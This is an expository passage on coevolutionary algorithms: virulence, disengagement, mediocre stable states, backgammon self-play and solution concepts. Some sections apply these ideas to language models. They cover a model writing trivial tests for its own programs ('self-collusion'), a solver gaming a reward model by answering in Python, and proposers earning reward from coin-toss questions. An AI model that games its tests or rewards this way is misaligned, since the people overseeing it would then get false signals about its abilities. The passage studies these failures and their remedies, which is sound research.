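Lowering virulence cannot re-engage populations that have already disengaged. If every parasite wins every contest, *x* is 1 for all of them and they tie at any virulence. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting runs in a disengaged state and finding that virulence made no difference to how long the populations took to engage. Virulence matters just afterwards, when a single parasite loses to a single host. At *v* = 1, that parasite will probably leave no offspring and the populations will disengage again, whereas at lower virulence it has the highest fitness.

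Cartlidge also tried the method on a harder problem, evolving networks of 45 comparisons to sort lists of 13 numbers. Each parasite carried 40 lists. He could measure the networks' true quality because a network that sorts all 8,192 possible lists of 0s and 1s will sort any list. Over 30 runs per setting, virulences of 0.75 and 0.5 produced significantly better networks than full virulence, the phantom parasite or random lists, especially in small populations. When contestants met at random, full virulence did not significantly beat random lists until each population had 100 members.

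### Is a varied population enough?

Disengaged populations lack variety in their scores, so an obvious remedy is to keep the candidates themselves varied. One common method is resource sharing, which makes each opponent worth one point and divides that point equally among the candidates that beat it. A candidate that beats one opponent no other candidate beats earns as much as a candidate that beats ten opponents that each lose to nine others as well.

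Cartlidge and Bullock compared this with reduced virulence in a matching game. Hosts and parasites were again strings of 100 bits, with 50 strings in each population, and each host met ten parasites. Each contest used either the positions where the parasite had 1s or those where it had 0s, and the host won if it matched the parasite in at least 30 of them. The more 1s a parasite had, the more likely the contest was to use its 1s. With 57 ones, the probability was 88%.

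A host made entirely of 1s wins nearly every contest about 1s and loses every contest about 0s. The designer would prefer a host that wins both kinds, but a host with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, in a pattern unrelated to the parasite's, would match only about 25 of the 50 ones in an evenly mixed parasite. To win both kinds of contest, a host has to match the parasites' patterns.

The typical runs went as follows:

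| | Without resource sharing | With resource sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Full virulence** | Hosts switched back and forth between 1s and 0s, with some disengagement | Half the hosts specialised in 1s and half in 0s |
| **Virulence of 0.5** | Hosts became generalists | Hosts split into specialists, then became generalists |

Resource sharing stopped the cycling, but two groups of specialists split the victories, and no host was good at both kinds of contest. Reduced virulence led to generalists because parasites no longer had to defeat every host that was weak in one half of the game.

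A diverse population can still lose every contest, and drift can even make a disengaged population more diverse. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore recommend using the two methods together. Their evidence for how the methods differ comes mainly from these individual runs, in a game they designed to have several traps.

### Choosing the virulence

If populations are sure to stay engaged, full virulence works best. Cartlidge tested this by having a single population play the numbers game against itself, so that neither side could get too far ahead of the other. After 600 generations, the averages over 30 runs were 99.1 ones at *v* = 1, 94.8 at *v* = 0.75 and 75.1 at *v* = 0.5.

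The last figure is less surprising than it looks. In a population that plays itself, the average candidate wins half its contests. If the best candidate wins nearly all of its contests, a virulence of 0.5 favours the average candidate, so selection no longer pushes the population in any direction. Mutation alone, at Cartlidge's usual setting for parasites, would produce about 75 ones.

The designer therefore wants the highest virulence that keeps the populations engaged, but that level depends on how lopsided the contest is. She may not know this in advance, and the imbalance can change or even reverse during a run. For example, when sorting networks become nearly perfect, the lists become the weaker side.

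Cartlidge's first automatic rule set *v* according to how many of the possible scores occurred. With five opponents and half a point for a draw, there are 11 possible scores. If eight of them occur among the candidates, the rule rates engagement at 7/10 and sets *v* to 0.7. It never sets *v* below 0.5. In the test where a population played itself, this rule produced an average of 99.2 ones, as good as full virulence. For sorting networks, it did no better than fixed virulences of 0.5 or 0.75.

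In 2011, Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud introduced a more gradual method. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, give its rule for changing the virulence from one generation to the next:

*v*ₜ₊₁ = *v*ₜ + Δₜ

Δₜ = *μ*Δₜ₋₁ + *α*(1 − *μ*)(*τ* − *X̄*ₜ)

*X̄* is the parasites' average score and *τ* is the target for it. When the average is above the target, virulence falls. *α* controls how fast virulence changes, and *μ* controls how much of the previous change carries over.

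The recommended values are 0.56 for *τ*, 0.0125 for *α* and 0.3 for *μ*. If the parasites' average stays at 0.9, the decline in virulence settles at about 0.004 per generation, and virulence takes roughly 60 generations to fall from 1 to 0.75. Populations can disengage faster than that, so the method uses a quicker rule for the first four generations.

This adaptive virulence worked on sorting networks and maze-navigating programs. It replaces one setting with three, although the same values suited several problems.

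### Replacing the strongest with the weakest

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge proposed substitution of the fittest as a method with no settings to adjust. Each generation, it measures the gap *δ* between the two populations' average scores. If the gap has grown, it replaces *nδ*^(1/*δ*) candidates, rounded up, in each population of size *n*.

If one side averages 0.75 and the other 0.25, *δ* is 0.5, and the number of individuals replaced in a population of 25 is 25 × 0.5², which rounds up to seven. On the losing side, copies of the best seven replace the worst seven, and every score rises by 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. On the winning side, copies of the worst seven replace the best seven, and every score falls by 0.5, down to a minimum of 0. These changes slow down the winning side and speed up the losing side.

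Like reduced virulence, this has to act early. When *δ* reaches 1, the formula replaces the whole population with itself, which changes nothing.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest*, compared the method with fixed and adaptive virulence in the numbers game. They tried 55 combinations of mutation settings, with 100 runs of 1,000 generations for each:

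| Method | Combinations with no disengagement in any run | Combinations where every run produced a perfect host |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed virulence | 11 | 18 |
| Adaptive virulence | 22 | 16 |
| Substitution of the fittest | 35 | 17 |

Substitution kept populations engaged much more reliably than adaptive virulence did, but this barely affected how often they produced a perfect host. One reason is that runs with adaptive virulence sometimes disengaged only after finding one.

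The same study tested the methods on meal and exercise plans. Each plan had an error between 0 and 1, which combined its nutritional value, exercise time, variety and fit with the user's preferences. One plan with an error of 0.67 included more than two kilograms of aubergine. After looking at examples like this, the experimenters set 0.33 as the highest acceptable error.

The parasites started with plans based on the user's physical data and preferences, and the hosts started with random ones. A plan won a contest if its error was lower than its opponent's. In 30 runs per setting, substitution of the fittest reached the acceptable level with populations of 130, while coevolution without a remedy needed populations of 260. Adaptive virulence kept the populations engaged more reliably here than substitution did, but substitution found significantly better plans. A fixed virulence of 0.75 did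 little to prevent disengagement but gave better plans than no remedy. So how long two populations stay engaged is a poor guide to the quality of what they produce.

With substitution, coevolution also produced better and more varied plans than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that minimised the error directly. However, the experimenters measured quality with their own formulas and did not ask users to judge the plans.

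### Rewarding opponents for varied scores

A more direct remedy would be to reward parasites for producing a wide range of scores among the hosts. Cartlidge considered this but objected that it would usually take more computation and be harder to adjust than virulence. Ashlock and colleagues tried it without success. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) explain in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* that the attempt failed because opponents that allow widely varying scores usually pose little challenge.

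Reduced virulence is similar to this failed scheme. If a parasite beats a share *x* of the hosts, and each host scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the variance of their scores is *x*(1 − *x*). With the virulence *v* set to 0.5, Cartlidge and Bullock's formula becomes 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is four times that variance. So when the best parasite wins every contest, a virulence of 0.5 rewards parasites for producing varied results. Higher virulences avoid the problem in part by giving the highest reward to parasites that win more than half their contests.

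The same reasoning applies when one language model (the proposer) writes problems for another (the solver). Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem and training favours the attempts that do better than the others. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, training has no attempt to favour, and the two models are disengaged on that problem. A designer could therefore set the proposer's reward to 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's success rate. The reward would be 1 for a problem the solver gets right half the time, 0.75 for one it gets right a quarter of the time, and 0 for an impossible one.

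This gives the proposer a reason to keep pace with the solver, since a problem that was worth 1 last month may be worth very little once the solver has learned the method. It also gives the proposer no reason to write problems that nobody could solve, whereas earning a point for each of the solver's failures would.

### What the new reward gives up

An opponent that is rewarded most for winning has a simple incentive to find weaknesses. The remedies are designed to weaken that incentive, which can lower the standard of play. Gomes and colleagues saw a related effect when they coevolved simulated predators and prey and rewarded both sides for new behaviour instead of winning. The best prey escaped in 37% of test contests on average, compared with 50% under ordinary selection. The predators did about as well as they did under ordinary selection, and both sides explored a wider range of behaviour.

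A moderate success rate is also a proxy, and a contestant can reach it without providing a useful test. A proposer could ask the solver to guess the result of a coin toss. The solver would be right half the time and the proposer would earn the full reward, but the solver would have no skill to learn. An ambiguous question with two equally likely answers could have the same effect. A parasite that resigned half its games at random would produce widely varying scores from which the designer could learn nothing about the hosts. This behavior would be specification gaming by most definitions, and the reward would have created the opportunity.

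Another weakness of reduced virulence is that its target depends on the best parasite. If the parasites all weakened together, the target would fall with them, and the formula would not penalise them for it. This did not happen in the matching game, where the parasites stayed hard to predict even at a virulence of 0.5. Cartlidge and Bullock attribute this to the hosts, which quickly beat any parasite that strayed far from an even mix of 1s and 0s.

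Random resignations would be easier to detect with two groups of hosts, because a parasite that resigns at random loses to both about equally often. Ficici and Pollack's friendly competitor method (1998) makes this comparison by rewarding parasites for losing to one population of hosts and beating another. A parasite must reliably separate the two to earn the full reward. Regret-based environment design also compares results on the same task. However, the friendly competitor method needs a third population, and its parasites gain by being easy for one set of hosts, whether or not those hosts win through skill.

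## When do opponents settle into play that is easy for both?

The friendly competitor method also requires parasites to beat a second group of hosts. Without that requirement, parasites would do best by letting every host win, and the hosts would be under no pressure to improve. Two sides can settle into similar play even if the designer never meant to reward it, as the imagined tag players do when they stay close together and tag each other back.

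When opponents settle into play that is easy for both and stay there, the result is called a mediocre stable state. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair modelled the name on the biologist John Maynard Smith's "evolutionarily stable strategy", which a few individuals playing differently cannot displace.

Authors use the term in two ways. Pollack and Blair mean an equilibrium in which neither side can gain by changing alone. Cartlidge and Bullock use it the same way. Such an equilibrium can include a population that splits into specialists, like the hosts in their matching game. Gomes and colleagues instead mean a cycle in which the populations keep returning to the same few solutions. Such a cycle can look like real competition because behaviour keeps changing, even though its quality stays the same.

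Both kinds of mediocre equilibrium differ from disengagement, in which selection stops because one side wins everything. In a mediocre equilibrium, selection still works, but it removes the candidates that depart from the arrangement. Treating disengagement can lead to a mediocre equilibrium. Cartlidge and Bullock found that lowering the parasites' virulence tended to keep the populations well engaged but make coevolution stagnate below the best possible level. They also point out that a virulence below 0.5 would encourage hosts and parasites to cooperate.

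### The teacher and the student

Pollack and Blair describe learning as a game between a teacher, who looks for the student's weaknesses, and a student, who wants to avoid correction. The designer wants the student to do well later, outside the lessons. A teacher whose payoff rises with the student's has a reason to ask easy questions, while one whose payoff falls as the student's rises may ask questions that are too hard to learn from.

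A program that plays against itself is both teacher and student, so the positions it sets should always be at about the right level. But it can also keep setting positions it already handles. In chess, for example, a player can hide its weaknesses by aiming for draws or always playing the same style of game. Two players can also take turns losing on purpose.

Pollack and Blair find the same problem in schools, where a student who gets every answer right may give the teacher a good evaluation for not asking harder questions. The table below shows invented payoffs for this example, with the teacher's first.

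| | Student learns the basics | Student learns everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher asks easy questions** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Teacher asks hard questions** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Suppose the teacher asks easy questions and the student learns only the basics. If she learned everything while the questions stayed easy, she would do more work for the same marks, and her payoff would fall from 3 to 2. If the teacher switched to hard questions while she knew only the basics, he would get wrong answers and a bad evaluation, and his payoff would fall from 3 to 0. Both would prefer hard questions and full knowledge, but they would have to switch together.

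Small numbers of mutants don't help the populations escape easy play either. In large populations of teachers and students who meet at random, teachers benefit from asking hard questions only if more than three-quarters of the students have learned everything, and students benefit from learning everything only if more than a fifth of the teachers ask hard questions.

Now suppose the teacher loses whatever the student gains. Easy questions and basic knowledge are no longer stable, because the teacher gains by switching to hard questions. The student then gains by learning everything. Once she has, the teacher does better with easy questions, and she can go back to the basics. Opposing payoffs keep the two players from settling into easy play, but the players now cycle.

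### How both sides narrow the game

Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain how two sides can come to specialise in the same part of a game. Suppose a game's positions fall into two regions, X and Y. If most games go into X, selection favours players that are good at X, even at the expense of skill at Y. Those players then gain by steering games into X, which strengthens the selection for skill at X.

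An opponent that evolves can break this loop. If one side keeps steering play into X, the other side becomes good at X too, and steering there no longer gives the first side an advantage. But if both sides can steer, a new loop may form, in which each side becomes good at X because the other keeps going there, and then goes there itself because it is good at X. Which of these happens depends on the game. Blair and Pollack therefore think coevolution can remove some opportunities for this kind of narrowing and create others.

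### A simple program that learned backgammon

In 1992, Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to play backgammon by having it play itself. A later version, TD-Gammon, became one of the best players in the world. Pollack and Blair suspected that this success came more from the game itself and the use of self-play than from Tesauro's learning algorithm. They tested this with one of the weakest methods available, a hill-climber, which makes random changes and keeps those that seem to help.

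Their network had 3,980 adjustable weights, all initially zero. It scored every position that a legal move could produce and chose the move that led to the best score. In each generation, the program added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger and played the two against each other. In the first version, any challenger that won more than half the games became the new champion.

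The players improved quickly at first and then "sank into mediocrity", but Pollack and Blair attributed the decline to luck. It can take hundreds of games to find out which of two similar players is better, so a weak challenger sometimes replaced a good champion.

They made three changes:

- The contestants played games in pairs, using the same dice rolls with the order of play reversed. Two identical networks would always win one game each.
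- A successful challenger no longer replaced the champion. The program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.
- A challenger had to win three games out of four at first, five out of six after 10,000 generations, and seven out of eight after 70,000.

The last change makes a large difference. If the games were independent, a challenger no better than the champion would pass the first test 31% of the time, the second 11% and the third 3.5%.

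Pollack and Blair measured progress against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The hill-climber won none of its games against PUBEVAL at the start, about a third after 20,000 generations and 40% after 100,000.

Only one of ten more runs with the same settings produced a competitive player, apparently because the tests became harder before the challengers were ready. Pollack and Blair then made the tests harder only when more than 15% of challengers were succeeding, and all ten runs produced competitive players.

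They also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, using champions saved from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the original run. Against the weakest champion, the learner improved quickly, then slowed down once it was winning most games. Against the strongest, it hardly improved until it started to win. Self-play, which used the current champion as the opponent, outperformed all three on average over four runs.

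### Why backgammon might escape

Pollack and Blair think several features of backgammon make mediocre stable states less likely. Draws are impossible. The dice keep producing new positions, so neither player can restrict the game to a narrow range of them, and almost any position can eventually lead to almost any other.

It is also hard to lose on purpose early in the game. To measure this, they sampled positions from games that their best network played against itself, and played each one out with 200 dice sequences. While the two players' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85%, so a few bad opening moves would not guarantee the opponent a win.

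Blair and Pollack extend the argument to Sims's cube contest, which has no dice. In theory, one species could always keep the cube on the left side of the arena while the other learned to handle it only on that side. But a creature that could handle the cube slightly further to the right would have an advantage, and its descendants could extend their range in small steps until they covered the whole arena. Chess and noughts-and-crosses have no such gradual path from one kind of position to another.

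The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly. It shows that a very simple method can learn backgammon through self-play, so reaching roughly that level did not require Tesauro's algorithm. To show that the dice or the absence of draws prevented a mediocre stable state, Pollack and Blair would have had to change those features and see whether learning failed. They present the explanation as a hypothesis and mention that Tesauro's published commentary on their paper differs somewhat from their conclusions.

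### When the payoffs leave room

Opponents can settle into easy play even in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss. Pollack and Blair cite a result by Michael Littman that suitable self-play leads to optimal play in games of this kind, but selection may not reward players the way the game does. If a champion keeps its place unless it loses, a draw is as good as a win. If a draw is also enough for its opponent to have offspring, neither has much reason to take risks. Alternating wins can have the same effect when each player only needs to win half its games.

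A single system that plays both sides may have an even simpler reason to keep its own task easy, because it can make up in one role for what it loses in the other. Suppose a language model writes both programs and the tests for them, with 70% of its reward depending on the share of tests the programs pass and 30% on the share they fail. If it writes trivial tests and the programs pass them all, it earns 0.7. If it writes demanding tests and the programs pass half, it earns 0.5. With equal weights, it would earn 0.5 either way and have no reason to prefer trivial tests.

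This depends on the two rewards being added together. If training rewards tests only for the failures they expose, and compares them only with other tests, trivial tests score badly even when the same network writes the programs. The network may still learn to favour its own habits, since its programs and tests draw on the same knowledge, but weak tests no longer directly increase its reward.

### Writing code and its tests

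Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call this problem "self-collusion". They argue that a model will write trivial tests for its own program if it can see the program, because the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. Developers can prevent this by hiding the program while the model writes the tests, but the tests are then generic and miss bugs specific to that program.

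Their solution is to train two models from the same checkpoint. The first writes programs and gets more reward when they pass. The second sees each program, writes five tests for it, and gets more reward when the program fails. To keep the second model from making up wrong answers, they run every test on a correct reference program. If the predicted output is wrong, they replace it with the right one, and if the test cannot run, they discard it.

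Half of the test-writer's reward is for valid tests and half for difficult ones. Difficulty depends on a "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier programs failed:

difficulty = ½(*P*ₒₗd − *P*ₙₑw + 1)

*P*ₒₗd is the share of stored tests that the program passes, and *P*ₙₑw is the share of new tests that it passes. Suppose a program passes 60% of the stored tests. New tests have a difficulty of 0.3 if it always passes them and 0.6 if it passes them 40% of the time. If all the tests are valid, the total rewards are 0.65 and 0.8 respectively, so trivial tests still receive a fairly high reward, but harder ones receive more.

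Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 9,688 programming problems. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the average scores on coding benchmarks were:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate models for code and tests | 56.95% |
| Tests written by people | 56.23% |
| One model for both, with the code hidden | 55.88% |

The separate models did best, but only by about one percentage point. These figures are also weak evidence of how serious self-collusion is, because the single model never saw its programs while writing tests. They measure what a developer might lose by hiding the programs to prevent self-collusion. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that a model that saw its programs would drift to trivial tests.

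The two models also had opposed rewards and a reference program to check the tests, so the separation may not fully explain the result. *ACE* (2026) uses a single model in both roles and relies more on outside data. The model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs that might break them. The inputs don't come with expected outputs, so the model can't make a test easier or harder by choosing the answer. Training also uses a separate set of tests with known correct answers, which the programs still have to face even if the model's own tests become weak.

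### When self-play turns to nonsense

Questions in ordinary language seldom have a reference program. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used one small language model as both a challenger that writes requests and a solver that answers them. A separate reward model scored the answers. The solver's reward was the score, and the challenger's was the negative of the average score, so one role gained what the other lost.

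The requests do not seem to have become easier. In one example from iteration 500, the challenger asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones in project-based learning. By iteration 1,000 it was asking for a working submarine supplied by a 12-litre scuba tank, and by iteration 1,500 for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

In some experiments, though, the exchange eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver often learned to answer most requests in Python, even when it clearly didn't help the person asking. Kuba and colleagues don't say how often runs failed this way. The solver was exploiting the reward model, which is ordinary specification gaming. The two sides weren't making play easy for each other, since a higher score for the solver meant a lower one for the challenger.

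To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues had a copy of the original model rate the quality of each exchange from 0 to 7, and added this rating to both roles' rewards. The criteria included whether the request was clear and the answer was useful. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged the trained models against the original on a set of standard requests. Self-play training produced a win rate of 40.1% without the quality rating and 40.6% with it, compared with 40.9% for ordinary training on existing requests. The original would win a third of comparisons against itself and tie another third. These tests used a different reward model from the one that had rewarded Python, so the half-point gain from adding the rating doesn't show how well it prevents that problem.

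The remedy also gives the challenger and the solver a common interest. A harder request now raises the challenger's reward only if it lowers the solver's score by more than it lowers the quality rating. If clear, simple requests get much better ratings than difficult ones, the challenger may do best by keeping its requests easy. Pollack and Blair associate this risk with a teacher whose reward rises with the student's. Kuba and colleagues report no such drift, but a quality rating might not reveal it, because an easy question with a good answer deserves a high rating.

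### Novelty and a little cooperation

Rewarding candidates for being different can also break up a settled arrangement. In novelty search, a program describes each candidate's behaviour with a few numbers, such as its average speed and its distance from the nearest wall. A candidate scores higher the more its numbers differ from those of the most similar candidates in the current population and a store of earlier ones. If all the candidates play the same easy strategy, that strategy no longer scores well.

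Gomes and colleagues tried this with their simulated predators and prey. Under ordinary selection, 23 of 30 runs converged on predators that drove around at full speed and chased any prey they saw. Two other strategies, in which predators waited for the prey to come close, worked about as well, but only one run explored them.

Rewarding only novelty on both sides produced worse prey, as described earlier. A mixed method, which scored candidates for novelty if their results were at least as good as the median and gave the rest zero, did better. Its best predators caught their prey in 91% of test contests, compared with 88% under ordinary selection, and its best prey escaped in 48%, compared with 50%. The predators also explored a wider range of effective strategies. Rewarding novelty this way therefore kept the search from narrowing without much loss of quality, but it did not clearly improve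 play, perhaps because ordinary selection already produced good predators.

The case for novelty search is stronger when coevolution is cooperative, with each population supplying one part of a joint solution. Parts that fit each other can be hard to improve, because a better version of one may not work with the current version of the other. *Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution* describes these searches as biased towards stability and uses novelty to counter the bias. Competing populations are presumably less prone to settle into an early equilibrium.

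A designer can also mix cooperation and competition. Anne and colleagues cite Ficici and Pollack's 1998 work on how hard it is to avoid both the collapse of one side and a stable equilibrium where neither side innovates. The friendly competitor method addresses both problems. Suppose a test's reward is the share of friendly hosts that pass it minus the share of hostile hosts that do. A test that every host passes or every host fails earns 0, while a test that all the friendly hosts and none of the hostile hosts pass earns 1. According to Anne and colleagues, Moran and Pollack found in 2019 that mixing cooperation and competition can increase complexity more than either alone.

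Brant and Stanley used a weaker form of cooperation in 2017, when they evolved mazes together with agents that had to solve them. An agent could reproduce if it solved a maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it. This rules out impossible mazes but gives solved mazes no advantage for being easier or harder, so any increase in difficulty has to come from variation rather than from a reward for defeating agents.

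### Collusion or a weak incentive?

Blair and Pollack compare these arrangements to a secret pact, though they acknowledge that this treats parts of the learning process as people. The teacher and student in the payoff table need no pact, because each does whatever gives it the highest payoff given what the other does. The same result would follow if neither knew the other existed, and selection can produce it in populations of candidates that cannot plan or communicate.

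On this view, "collusion" is a misleading name for a weak incentive, and the remedy is to change the payoffs. The word fits better when two players take turns losing, because that requires coordination, even if evolution produced it. If the players could recognise each other, they might go easy on each other and play hard against everyone else. A test against outsiders would then overstate how well they usually play.

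An experiment could show whether a model that writes its own tests makes them trivial because the rewards for programs and tests are pooled or because one model does both jobs. One version would let a single model see its programs while writing tests, but reward the tests only for exposing failures. Another would give the same rewards to two separate models. If both versions produced equally demanding tests, the pooled reward would be the likely cause of trivial ones. If the single model still wrote easier tests for its own programs, changing the rewards would not be enough, and developers would have a better reason to use separate models for the two roles.

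## What is a coevolutionary algorithm searching for?

A language model that writes trivial tests for its own programs may be doing what its reward favours, even though its designer wanted something else. In his doctoral thesis, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2004), Sevan Ficici argued that cycling, disengagement and the other known failures all come from this kind of mismatch. He blamed a lack of rigour about what counts as a solution.

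With a fixed fitness function, the solution is the candidate with the highest score. In coevolution, a candidate has a separate result against every opponent, and there are several reasonable ways to combine those results to decide what counts as a solution. A solution concept is the formal rule for deciding this. As Service explains in *Co-optimization* (2008), it specifies what form an answer takes, which may be one candidate, a set of candidates or a probabilistic mix of them, and which answers are solutions. Ficici argued that every coevolutionary algorithm implements some solution concept, whether or not the designer chose one.

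### One table, several answers

Suppose three candidates take three tests, and higher scores are better.

| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 | 0 |

The main concepts that Service defines give different answers:

- The highest average score, also called maximum expected utility, picks A. Service describes this as one of the most common concepts in the field.
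- The best worst case, or maximin, picks B, the only candidate that never scores zero.
- The Nash equilibrium is an even mix of A and C.
- The Pareto-optimal set contains all three, because none of them dominates another.
- A stricter concept requires a single candidate to be the best on every test. Here it has no solution.

To find the Nash equilibrium, we can treat the test as chosen by an opponent who wants a low score. A player who splits evenly between A and C averages 5 whichever test the opponent picks. The opponent can hold the average to 5 by choosing test 3 half the time. A and C then each average 5 and B averages only 4, so neither player gains by changing alone.

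The 5 is guaranteed only if the opponent can't see which candidate will play. An opponent who chooses the test after seeing the candidate can hold either A or C to zero, so B becomes the best choice.

The highest average has a different weakness. It depends on how many tests of each kind are on the list. If the list contained three copies of test 3, C would average 6 and A only 4. The copies would not change the answer under the other concepts.

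A designer who wanted a candidate that never fails badly would be suspicious of A, which scores badly on test 3 and makes up for it on the other tests. She might well call that gaming, but A is the best candidate if the criterion is the highest average. Someone who wanted a high average would find B just as odd, since it does poorly on every test and still wins under maximin.

### The concept an algorithm implements

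An ordinary two-population algorithm selects on subjective fitness, here the average score against the current tests. If most candidates are A, test 3 spreads. C then scores best and takes over. This favours tests 1 and 2, which bring back A.

A designer who wanted the highest average over all three tests would want A, which the algorithm finds and then loses in every cycle. One who wanted the best worst case would do worse, because they would want B, and B is never the top scorer on any mixture of tests, however long the algorithm runs. If a share *s* of the current tests are test 3, A averages 10(1 − *s*) and C averages 10*s*. At least one of these averages is 5 or more, and B always scores 4.

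The slide *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* proposes a generalisation of the Pareto set, under which the solution to rock-paper-scissors is all three moves together. A population that cycles through the moves therefore finds every part of the solution, and fails only because it doesn't keep the moves it finds.

### Can more search make the answer worse?

Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, considered an algorithm that stores everything it discovers and periodically outputs its best answer so far. He showed that only some solution concepts guarantee that these answers keep improving, a property called monotonicity, and that the one implemented by the conventional coevolutionary algorithm does not.

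The problem arises, for example, when the search reports the candidate with the highest average score on the tests found so far. Suppose there are five tests, of which A passes three and C passes the other two. The search first finds a test that A passes, and reports A. It then finds the two tests that C passes, and reports C. When it finds the last two tests, it reports A again. The second report was worse than the first, even though the search kept everything it had found.

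Ficici compared answers using a preference relation that Service also adopts. Answer A is preferred to answer B if every collection of candidates and tests in which B is a solution is part of a larger collection in which A is a solution. Roughly, the preferred answer holds up better as more candidates and tests are discovered.

The search drops a Nash equilibrium when it finds an alternative that one player would gain by switching to. That equilibrium cannot return while the alternative stays in memory, because the player could still gain by switching to it, whatever else the search finds.

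This guarantee is limited because the reported equilibrium accounts only for the strategies discovered so far. Suppose D scores 5, 3 and 3 on three tests, E scores 4, 4 and 2, and the search discovers the tests in that order. The candidate in the equilibrium is D after the first test, E after the second and D again after the third. Across all three tests, D's worst score is 3 and E's is 2, so switching from D to E made the reported candidate more vulnerable. The full equilibrium does not repeat, because D is first paired with test 1 and later with a mix of tests 2 and 3. Choosing the candidate with the best worst case also gives D, then E, then D. That answer consists of a single candidate, so the return to D means this criterion is not monotonic.

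### Memories for an equilibrium

An algorithm can benefit from monotonicity only if it stores enough of what it has found. A hall of fame usually keeps candidates because they won, but de Jong points out in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* that testing against a sample of past winners does not guarantee progress. He and others therefore designed archives for particular solution concepts.

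The Nash memory, which Ficici and Pollack introduced in 2003, keeps two sets of strategies. One holds the mix that is the current answer, and the other holds strategies outside the mix that may matter later. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the search finds rock, then paper. Paper becomes the answer, and rock goes into storage. When the search finds scissors, which beat paper, the memory computes a mix that doesn't lose on average to any of the three moves, which is one third of each. Without rock in storage, scissors would have become the answer, and rock could later have replaced them.

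The guarantee holds only if the memory has no size limit. *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function* (Manning, 2010) notes that this could be an obstacle in a large game such as Othello, and uses a memory of limited size. The original method also required both sides to choose from the same strategies. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extends it to contests where the two sides choose from different strategies, such as those between sorting networks and lists for them to sort.

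Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The program starts with a few policies for each side, plays them against each other to fill in a payoff table, and computes a mix for each side, often the Nash equilibrium of the table. It then trains a new policy for each side to do as well as possible against the other side's mix, adds these policies to the table and repeats.

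In the example with three candidates, the program might start with A and test 1. The best reply to A is test 3, and the best reply to test 3 is C. With A and C facing tests 1 and 3, the equilibrium is an even mix on both sides. B scores only 4 against this mix and test 2 is no harder than test 1, so the program has nothing useful to add. It has found the Nash equilibrium without including B. But in a real game, training finds only an approximate best reply, so failing to find a better policy doesn't prove that none exists.

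### Archives of candidates and tests

De Jong's archive, IPCA, is designed to search for the Pareto-optimal set and assumes that each candidate either passes or fails each test. He calls progress monotonic if it meets two conditions. Once a candidate in the archive can pass a group of tests, the archive must always contain a candidate that can pass that whole group. Each update must also add a candidate that passes a group of tests no single candidate in the archive could pass before.

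Some older methods with guarantees can get stuck. Rosin's covering competitive algorithm looks for a player that beats every stored opponent, then for an opponent that beats every stored player. The algorithm stalls if no single candidate can pass all the tests, as with tests 1 and 3 in the example. De Jong finds the same problem with Stanley and Miikkulainen's rule that a new champion must beat all previous champions.

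Keeping only the best candidates and the most demanding tests doesn't work either. Suppose a candidate passes an easy test but fails a hard one, and the archive drops the easy test as redundant. If the next candidate passes the hard test but would have failed the easy one, it appears better and replaces the first. The archive then has no candidate that passes the easy test. De Jong shows that keeping a second layer of candidates and tests, or any fixed number of layers, can fail in a similar way.

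IPCA therefore never discards a test it has accepted. It accepts a new test if the test shows that a new candidate is worth keeping. It accepts a new candidate only if no stored candidate dominates it or has the same results, and removes a candidate only if another dominates it.

The proof follows from how the archive removes and accepts candidates. When the archive removes a candidate, the one that dominates it passes all the same stored tests, so the archive loses no ability. When the archive accepts a candidate, no earlier candidate could pass all the tests that the new one passes. An earlier candidate that did would have dominated or matched the new one, which the archive would then have rejected.

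De Jong tried this on a version of the numbers game with three skills, in which each test examined one skill. He rounded skills down to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before each contest. A mutation changed a skill by between −0.15 and +0.1, so by mutation alone a candidate at 0.25 needed at least three improvements before any test could detect a difference. On average over 50 runs, candidates evolved with IPCA improved steadily on their weakest skill. The same search without the archive quickly got worse, as did a standard coevolutionary algorithm. The drawback was that the collection of tests kept growing.

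MaxSolve, which Nolfi and Pagliuca's comparison includes in modified form, aims for the highest average. With pass-or-fail tests, this means finding candidates that pass the most tests. Yo and de Jong report that it guarantees monotonic improvement, which is compatible with the example of five tests if improvement means passing more of the tests discovered so far. In that example, the reported candidate passes one known test, then two, then three, even though the second candidate passes fewer of the five tests than the first.

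### How long does it take to find a solution?

Yo and de Jong qualify these guarantees. An archive improves only if the search supplies sufficiently diverse candidates, and when they wrote, nobody had proved how fast it would improve. Getting close to a solution could therefore take too long to be practical.

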